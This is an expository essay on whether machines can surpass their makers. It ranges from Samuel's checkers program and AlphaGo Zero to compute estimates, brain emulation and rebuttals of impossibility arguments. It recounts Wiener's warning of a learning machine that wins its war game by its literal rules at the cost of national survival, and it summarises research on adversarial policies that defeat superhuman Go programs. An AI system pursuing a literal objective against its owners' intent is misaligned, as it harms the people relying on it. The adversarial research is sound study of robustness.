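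The program practiced by playing against itself, as two players that Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights as it played, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically, in case small changes could no longer improve them. Over the first 28 games, the program's play improved from extremely poor to what observers called "better-than-average".

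Samuel was no expert, so beating him was a modest feat, but Lovelace's objection seemed to rule it out. He had resisted giving the program standard openings, and he admitted that he had been unable to define some ideas experts appeared to use. He did supply the aim, though. The program always counted having more pieces as good, and Samuel would not let learning change that. He noted that if the sign on the piece count had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

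### The game against Robert Nealey

In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls a "self-described" checkers master. The win made the program famous. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls the program a monumental achievement for its day, but says it also gave the false impression that checkers was solved, which led researchers to largely ignore the game for over 25 years.

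Nealey does not seem to have played like a master. The blog brainwagon reviews the game with help from Jonathan Schaeffer, the Alberta computer scientist who later led work on Chinook, a much stronger program. Schaeffer says the game was virtually a draw until Nealey made one terrible move. Several years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described a greatly improved program that was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

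These doubts don't affect the 1959 result, which required the program to beat only Samuel. But they show that one game can prove little when nobody has checked how good the opponent is. Chinook lost a world championship match in 1992 and took the title in 1994, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of his health after six draws. By 1996, according to the University of Alberta, Chinook was much stronger than any human. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

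### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought Samuel's result had serious consequences. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science in 1960, he argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and gave checkers programs as his example. He thought people might eventually understand anything such a machine did, but perhaps only after it had finished. He imagined a machine that learned from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game did not match what its owners wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

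Samuel published a refutation in Science that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was right about aims, since his program played to win pieces because he had told it to. His sentence is harder to reconcile with his own paper on the question of skill, because the paper reported that the program played better than he could. Wiener's warning did not depend on a machine having a will. His examples were stories such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which magic grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. Give-away checkers supports both men, since a programmer who got one sign wrong would have a machine that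 steadily improved at losing.

Samuel never came to share Wiener's later worries. In comments on an earlier Wiener paper, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called them an "almost paranoid obsession" and said that they had proved largely unjustified. He also said that Wiener had made the opposite error in 1952 by assuming that tasks that were difficult for computers were impossible for them.

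### Deep Blue

Forecasts about chess varied in accuracy. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted a computer world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Wiener's friends in the field expected a program to reach master level 10 to 25 years after 1960, and Belle earned a master's rating in the United States in 1983.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the search half of Samuel's method on a much larger scale. Its 480 specialized chips examined up to about 200 million positions a second. Engineers built in about 8,000 features for scoring those positions, such as king safety and rook placement, and set most of the weights themselves. Grandmasters helped test the machine and prepare its openings.

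Garry Kasparov won his first match against IBM's Deep Blue, in February 1996, by 4–2. He lost the second, in May 1997, by 3½–2½, with one win, two losses and three draws. Six games is a small sample, and he resigned one in a position that analysts later thought he could have drawn. He suspected that humans had helped the program during the match, and IBM turned down a rematch. But programs kept improving, and in 2006 Deep Fritz, running on hardware that anyone could buy, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2.

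Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and nobody on its team could have given him a serious game, so the program played far better than its makers. But much of its chess knowledge came from people, and a sceptic could say it was just applying that knowledge at enormous speed.

### AlphaGo Zero

The same method failed at Go, in which two players place stones on a board and try to surround territory. A player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and counting stones doesn't come close to showing who is ahead. Strong players judge positions by eye and cannot fully explain how. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

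AlphaGo had first trained on records of human games. Its successor, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used none. AlphaGo Zero learned as follows:

1. A neural network starts with random settings. For any position it gives a probability p for each move and a number v between −1 and 1, which estimates who will win.
2. Before each move in a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of moves to a new position, gets the network's estimate there, and uses it to update the value of every move on the way. Simulations favour moves that have done well so far, and moves the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried.
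3. The program picks its move according to how often the simulations chose each one. These proportions are called π.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
5. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its error on positions from these games.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large, the error is:

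error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting the winner. For a player who went on to win, it is 0.64 if the network gave v = 0.2 and 0.01 if it gave v = 0.9. The second part is smallest when the network's move probabilities match the search's. Searching finds better moves than the network does alone, so the network learns to imitate the search, and a better network then makes the next search stronger. Samuel's program corrected its scores on the same principle. A new network replaced the current best only if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games against it, much as Alpha had to beat Beta.

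After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later abandoned some of them.

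DeepMind's engineers supplied the rules of Go, the symmetry of the board, the structure of the network and the training procedure, but no opinions on good play. So the objection that a machine only applies human knowledge faster no longer works here.

### What a game gives its designer

Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero show that people can build a program that is better at a particular task than any person, including its makers. But games are unusually convenient tasks because their rules are exact, a computer can play them millions of times for little more than the price of electricity, and the final position shows who won. Mathematics offers a similarly clear test when a computer can check a proof. Someone running a school or a foreign ministry waits years for results, argues about what caused them, and cannot try again under the same conditions.

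One reason Samuel gave in 1959 for choosing checkers was that its rules were definite and known, and he added that "many problems of economic importance" lack such rules. Ashby also thought chess might be a misleading test, but because good solutions are easier to find in natural systems than in chess. Small changes in natural systems usually have small effects, whereas moving one chess piece by one square can change the value of a position abruptly. Both men can be right, because Samuel was discussing how to state a problem and Ashby how to search for its solution.

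Winning at Go is also weak evidence of general ability, since a narrow system can do it. In 2017 DeepMind used nearly the same procedure, under the name AlphaZero, to reach superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go, but it had to train a separate network for each game.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Even within Go, a program that plays at a superhuman level can have weaknesses an opponent can learn to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a free program that learned Go largely by playing itself. The attacking programs played repeatedly against a fixed version of KataGo's network and learned what worked. The best one won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

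The attacker was not good at Go by ordinary standards. It let KataGo form a closed ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger, which most human players would notice, until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The trick also worked on other leading Go programs.

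Samuel had met a milder form of the problem. He wrote that his program "was frequently fooled by bad play on the part of its opponent", and he changed its learning rule so that this would happen less often. A program that learns from sensible games gets little practice against opponents who deliberately play strangely.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three remedies in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, which largely stopped the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 91 percent of its games. The researchers then put a program through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a new attacker still won 81 percent. They also replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, and the resulting program lost 78 percent of its games against an attacker. Most of the successful new attacks were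 variations on the ring.

KataGo still plays far better than its makers in any normal game, so Lovelace's objection still fails despite these defeats. But the defeats show that a long run of wins measures a program's strength only against the kinds of opponent it has met. The people who beat KataGo also needed another program to find the weakness that Pelrine then learned to use.

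## The human brain as evidence that such a mind can exist

Each game-playing program is better than people at one kind of task, but the human brain is the only system we know of that can do nearly everything people care about. People who think engineers can build a more capable mind therefore usually start from the fact that brains exist. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared this to the time before aeroplanes, when birds, bats and insects already showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible.

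### The argument step by step

1. A human brain is a physical system whose parts obey physical laws.
2. Evolution produced it without foresight.
3. Nothing we know suggests that it is the best possible mind.
4. So minds more capable than ours are possible in principle.

Chalmers supports step 1 by saying that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, in the sense of a complex system of law-governed parts. Someone could reply that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for one this strong, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled. A separate objection, that the brain is physical but no computer can model it, does not challenge step 1.

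Human brains show that a population of brains can together do any human task, with each task costing one person's labour. They don't show that a single brain can do everything people can do, as AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, points out. If each brain could hold only enough information for one career, a machine that could do every career would need far more storage than a brain and might cost far more.

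Step 3 is partly an appeal to ignorance. AI Impacts says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room there is above human performance, and for some tasks there is none, since people can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. But if the most capable person alive never forgot a proof she had read, and was otherwise unchanged, she would do at least as well as before on every ability and better on one. To deny step 4, one would have to hold that physics rules out a person with this one improvement, and nobody has proposed a law that would rule her out.

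Evolution favours traits that lead to more offspring, and a cleverer animal that needs more food or takes longer to mature may leave fewer. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the physical limit on intelligence. Chalmers doesn't find it very plausible that we are at such a limit, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards.

The argument does not establish how far other minds could surpass ours. Chalmers notes that Good's chain of machines designing better machines assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If a 10 percent improvement instead led to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent. The resulting machine would be more capable than its makers, but most people would not call it a superintelligence.

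### What a machine can have that a brain cannot

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists physical advantages that machines have over brains. The figures for speed and size below come from Joseph Carlsmith's summary of these advantages, as quoted by AI Impacts.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Firing or switching rate | hundreds of times a second at most | about 2 billion times a second |
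| Signal speed | hundreds of metres a second at most | 300 million metres a second, using light |
| Size | must fit in a skull | can fill a warehouse |
| Power | about 20 watts | as much as the owner can supply |
| Copying | no known method | exact, like any other file |

By these figures, a computer switches about ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, and its signals travel about a million times as fast. This comparison somewhat overstates the computer's advantage, because a processor's clock tick and a neuron's firing do different amounts of work, and a brain has more than 100 trillion connections between neurons, many of them active at once. Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence. Still, a mind that thought exactly as we do but a thousand times faster would do thirty years of thinking in eleven days.

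The brain is far more energy-efficient than computers. Ten of the graphics processors common in data centres around 2020 could together perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which may be roughly what a brain does, but they drew about 3,000 watts, 150 times as much as a brain. This difference matters more for the cost of running artificial minds than for how capable they could be, because a data centre can buy more electricity, whereas our ancestors had to find food for every extra watt.

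A digital mind's largest advantage over a brain may be that it can be copied. Each new doctor needs decades of schooling, no matter how many have already been trained. Engineers who have trained one capable system can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and can edit a copy without risking the original.

### From possible to feasible

AI Impacts illustrates the difference between what is possible and what is feasible with a waterfall whose water is arranged exactly as it was at Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes. Such a waterfall is possible, because it has just existed, but people may never be able to recreate it.

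Recreating Niagara Falls as it was ten minutes ago is hard for two reasons. The phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" picks out an arrangement of water but doesn't tell a builder where each drop should go. Even with a fairly detailed list, a builder could not place the drops precisely enough, so small errors would grow until the copy diverged from the original. AI Impacts thinks neither problem applies to superhuman AI, so it treats the physical possibility of such AI as strong evidence that people can make it. It defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually all tasks and substantially surpass them at some, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

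AI Impacts seems right about precision. Nobody needs to reproduce one particular mind exactly, since human brains differ a great deal from one another and still work. The problem of specification is harder to dismiss, because "a mind more capable than ours" is also a description that doesn't include how to build the thing it names.

In a note, AI Impacts gives a second example, the hash function, which fits this worry better than the waterfall. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. Anyone can instantly check whether a particular file produces a given string, but finding a file that does can be practically impossible. Capable minds might likewise be practically impossible to find by searching, even if they are easy to recognise.

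The main evidence against the view that such a mind could exist but be infeasible to find is that searches for capable systems do succeed. AlphaGo Zero's training found a superhuman Go player from a random start in days because small improvements led to larger ones. Finding an input that produces a given output of a good hash function is much harder because a near miss gives no clue to the answer. AI Impacts argues that current systems already recognise images and write human-like language at some level of performance, so it would be somewhat surprising if reaching human level required methods so different that it was impossible.

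Chalmers expects builders who reach human-level intelligence to surpass it if their method is extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent would have to argue that human designers run out of ability exactly when they reach their own level. Chalmers admits this is possible but sees little reason to believe it.

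### What evolution's success tells engineers

Chalmers also argues directly from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence with no intelligence or forethought to guide it, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this argument. They compare two hypotheses about how easily intelligence evolves. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. Under Hard Intelligence, evolution needs such extraordinary luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces them. Given enough planets, human-level brains would still evolve on some, and every civilisation that evolved would find that evolution had produced its ancestors, however rarely that happens. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses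 is therefore 1, and our own existence is not evidence for one over the other.

Whether that is correct depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, and a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

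Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin lands heads, but only 1 percent are if it lands tails, so finding yourself in one of them makes the odds 100 to 1 in favour of heads. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails produces a thousand people and heads only ten, so you start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of tails. Your room number cancels those odds, leaving heads and tails equally likely.

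Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that we evolved does not favor either Hard or Non-hard Intelligence. The Self-Indication Assumption favors Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many beings like us would exist if it were true. No fossil evidence could outweigh that factor, which is a reason to distrust the assumption. The assumption would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as we gave that idea any nonzero chance.

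Anyone who rejects that reasoning needs evidence that the selection effect does not affect. Shulman and Bostrom look for abilities that evolved outside our own line of descent, because observers are not guaranteed to see those. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use independently. So did crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

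This evidence makes it less likely that learning, memory or tool use was the hard part of evolving intelligence. It cannot rule out that all these animals inherited something that evolved by luck, such as the neuron, or that the step from crow to human intelligence was hard. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve, but that the record excludes many ways in which it could have been hard, so evolution should still raise our confidence that AI is feasible.

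Engineers would also not have to repeat all of evolution's luck. If the improbable event was the origin of life or a long period without a meteor impact, AI designers can ignore it. They have more reason to worry if it was the evolution of the neuron. The selection effect weakens the inference from evolution to engineering but does not affect the existence proof.

### How much computation a brain does

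People have long tried to predict when machines will think by asking when computers will match the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and measured that power in floating point operations (single additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions).

He gives most weight to a count of the signals that neurons send each other. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which he thinks would also be enough to account for learning and for determining when each neuron fires.

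A second method starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, and scales up to the whole brain. Scaling up Moravec's old estimate for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Newer neural network models of the retina give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰, though Carlsmith trusts those less. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do what the brain does, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10²¹ are needed.

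Thirty years is roughly 10⁹ seconds, so on Carlsmith's central figure a brain does this much computing by the age of thirty:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its 2023 language model, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025. The table shows the operations in each training run as a multiple of those in thirty years of brain activity.

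| Brain's operations a second | Operations in thirty years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times | 50,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | one fifth | 5 times |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, GPT-4's training used 20 times as much computing as a person's brain does by the age of thirty, yet GPT-4 could not do many things that an ordinary thirty-year-old does easily. So either the brain does far more computing than Carlsmith thinks, or the amount of computing does not by itself determine ability.

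There are good reasons to think that matching the brain's computation is not enough to match its abilities. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not how to build one. His figure assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. A language model also learns mostly from text, while a child handles objects, talks to people and sees what happens. And evolution has already shaped a baby's brain, so it does not start from random settings. The 10²⁴ operations do not include the computation that evolution would take to reproduce.

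Shulman and Bostrom estimated the missing part. They put the number of neurons in all the animals alive at any one time at about 10²⁵. A very simple model of one neuron needs 1,000 operations a second. To squeeze a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life:

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second

Estimates of the computing power needed to replay the evolution of intelligence range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the model of the neuron is. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷, and Shulman and Bostrom calculated that even another century of the usual progress in chips would not close the gap. Engineers could reduce the computation by avoiding much of evolution's waste, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.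 Whether this approach is feasible depends on the size of that reduction, and nobody knows whether it would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

These estimates weaken the objection that nobody could build a large enough computer. By Carlsmith's central estimate, people built one years ago. In 2010 Chalmers already thought that the main bottleneck was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

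### Copying a brain

Copying a brain would be one way to avoid searching for the right software. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will be as intelligent as the original. He adds that copying alone only reaches human level, because past a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. To go further, people would have to run the copy faster, join many copies together, modify them, or learn from them how to build something else.

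*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation reproduces the brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause them, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would have the memory or report that it was missing.

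Researchers have made the most progress in mapping the brain's wiring. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. The one scientists have used most for the adult fruit fly covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In 2026 the Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

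In March 2026 Andregg, the head of Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that a fly connectome with a simple neuron model was controlling a simulated body with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later the company gave a more modest account in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026). The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom itself and eats. But separate controllers, which the team trained to imitate real flies, move its legs. The brain model steers these controllers through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the team chose by hand how strongly each of those few acts. Signals from the virtual fly's eyes barely affect its behavior.

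Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington then attached a model of a nematode worm's 300 or so neurons to a fly's body and trained the combination until it walked, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A walking fly is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is good, since it is almost as likely with a bad model. Eon's Philip Shiu accepted that its system was "not a full blown copy of a fly". His earlier model is better evidence because, without a body or trained controllers, it recovered much of how a fly's brain handles feeding and grooming.

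After the male fly map came out, people online posted simulated fly brains that played video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how they worked and wrote in September that "we have not uploaded flies". The Beat Saber player was overtrained on one track, made little use of its visual input, and failed on other tracks.

A mouse brain is much harder because it has about 70 million neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published the wiring of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, along with recordings of activity from many of its neurons. Later that year a team including the Allen Institute ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer. The model had nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. The team built it from databases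 of cell types and connections, so it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the same research, shows the trend reaching $1 per neuron in 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. It says that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. For a human brain, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both suggest the next few decades. These forecasts are not independent, because Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay, and Anton Arkhipov, who works at the Allen Institute, are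 both authors of the 2025 report. Shiu is also an author of that report.

A map of the wiring leaves out much of what the neurons do. Nobody has recorded the individual firings of even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most such maps lack the molecular detail that determines how strongly a synapse acts, and researchers still cannot reliably predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and connections. They have few measurements of the chemicals that change a whole circuit's behaviour when an animal is hungry or afraid, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models still omit these chemicals. It is also unclear whether a faithful copy needs glia, the brain's cells other than neurons, or how much detail it needs about how synapses change with learning. Scientists have had the worm's wiring since 1986, but even for that animal the data are still incomplete.

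## Three attempts to prove it impossible

Nobody has yet emulated even a worm's brain, but that shows only that the job is hard. Some philosophers and scientists have tried to show that building a mind like ours is impossible, either in principle or in practice. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that a computer could in principle think as people do, but argue that nobody could train one in a realistic amount of time. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the brain is wholly physical, but argue that nobody will ever have a good enough mathematical model of it.

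### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Mathematicians can write down axioms and rules of proof so precisely that a computer could check every step. Suppose one such system, F, covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, about whole numbers, that is true exactly if F contains no proof of G. If F contained a proof of G, it would also contain a proof of G's opposite, which would make it inconsistent. So F contains no proof of G, which means G is true.

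Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, used this result in 1961 to argue that minds are not machines:

1. Suppose a mathematician's mind works like a computer program. Then some system F can prove exactly what she can prove.
2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician follows Gödel's reasoning and sees that G is true.
4. She has established something that F cannot prove, so her mind does not work like F.
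5. The same reasoning applies to every other system, so no program is equivalent to her mind.

Engineers cannot avoid this limit by adding G to the axioms, because the enlarged system has a new sentence that it cannot prove. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

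The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a computer that uses F can normally prove this implication too. It cannot prove G itself because, as Gödel also showed, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The mathematician gets further than the computer only if she knows that F is consistent. She may have good reasons to believe this about a textbook system, but in Lucas's argument F covers everything she could ever prove, so she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction.

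People have been wrong about much simpler cases. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system from axioms that he took to be truths of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call this a core objection to Lucas and Penrose. They trace it to Turing's 1950 paper and cite later versions by Chalmers (1995) and by LaForte, Hayes and Ford (1998). Turing remarked that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. Chalmers argued that a reasoner who is certain of her own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

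The sentence "Lucas will never believe this sentence" makes the same point more simply. If Lucas believes it, it is false. If he is careful never to believe it, it is true, and everyone else can say so without error. Nobody would conclude that the rest of us have a power of insight that Lucas lacked.

Gödel's theorem also does not limit a program that sometimes contradicts itself and later corrects the mistake, as people do. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent.

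### A theorem about accuracy and trust

Panigrahy, of Google Research, and Sharan, of the University of Southern California, use Gödel's method to prove something narrower. They consider an AI system that may answer a question or say "don't know", and they define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trust the system if they assume that it is accurate.
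- The system reasons at human level if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Their theorem is that no system has all three. In the simplest version of the proof, a programmer writes a short program that queries the AI system, A, about whether the program itself will eventually stop. The program runs forever if A answers yes and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

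An accurate A cannot output that the program will stop, because that output would make the prediction false. So the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this proof and know that the program stops, but A itself has to output "don't know". Retraining A to handle this program does not help, because someone can write a new program about the retrained system.

The difficulty also arises for finite problems. For any time limit T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a question about whether a route exists between two points in a network of size T. The system needs nearly T steps to answer it, while a person who trusts the system has a short proof whose length does not grow with T. They also prove a similar result for systems that give probabilities.

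The theorem supports one part of Lucas's argument, that people who trust A can prove something A cannot, but it does not support his conclusion that people are not machines. Suppose a person called Alice takes A's place and the program asks her whether it will stop. If Alice is never wrong, she cannot answer, but Bob, who trusts her, can. A second computer with A's accuracy among its axioms could write the same proof as Bob, because the advantage comes from being outside the system in question rather than from being human.

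Panigrahy and Sharan say they do not aim to separate all AI from human reasoning, and that a system with these limits could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A machine that outperformed people at everything except puzzles about itself would be a superintelligence by most definitions. Their result matters more to people who hope for a very capable system they can also trust never to be wrong.

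### The cost of learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it. They deny that anyone can build such a machine through machine learning, and quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

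They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia has error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it. The examples come from a distribution D, and n measures how long a description the situations need. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which:

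probability that A's behaviour fits the situation ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours and |Bₛ| is the number that people might show in situation s, so the fraction is the success rate of a random choice. If people might do any of 5 things out of 1,000, a random choice fits 0.5 percent of the time, and A only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia can also fail on some attempts, as long as the chance of finding such a program stays above a similar bound.

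The theorem is that this problem, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. When n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer performing a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to complete 10³⁰ steps. Like most such results, the theorem depends on an unproved conjecture, closely related to P ≠ NP, that nearly all computer scientists believe.

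The proof reduces one problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, to another. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a computer receives examples that each consist of a string of bits and a label, 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the computer must determine which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable.

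Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could feed it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the resulting program on new examples. The program would beat chance if and only if a perfect predictor existed, so Ingenia's method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. They add that engineers cannot avoid the theorem by having a system learn one human ability at a time, because if the abilities could then be combined quickly, engineers would have a fast method for learning all of them together, which the theorem rules out.

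### Guerzhoy's objection

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof never uses any fact about people. He notes that van Rooij and colleagues describe D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behaviour very well without contradicting Hirahara's result, because it could still fail on those artificial examples.

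To show that the proof is flawed, he replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs that researchers have sorted by what they show. The same reasoning would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have been doing since 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivially easy.

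Guerzhoy reads the proof as showing only that no single method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, which computer scientists had known since the 1980s. That doesn't mean any particular pattern is hard to learn. Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone predicting chess moves, for instance, can rule out nearly every conceivable move in advance because players obey the rules.

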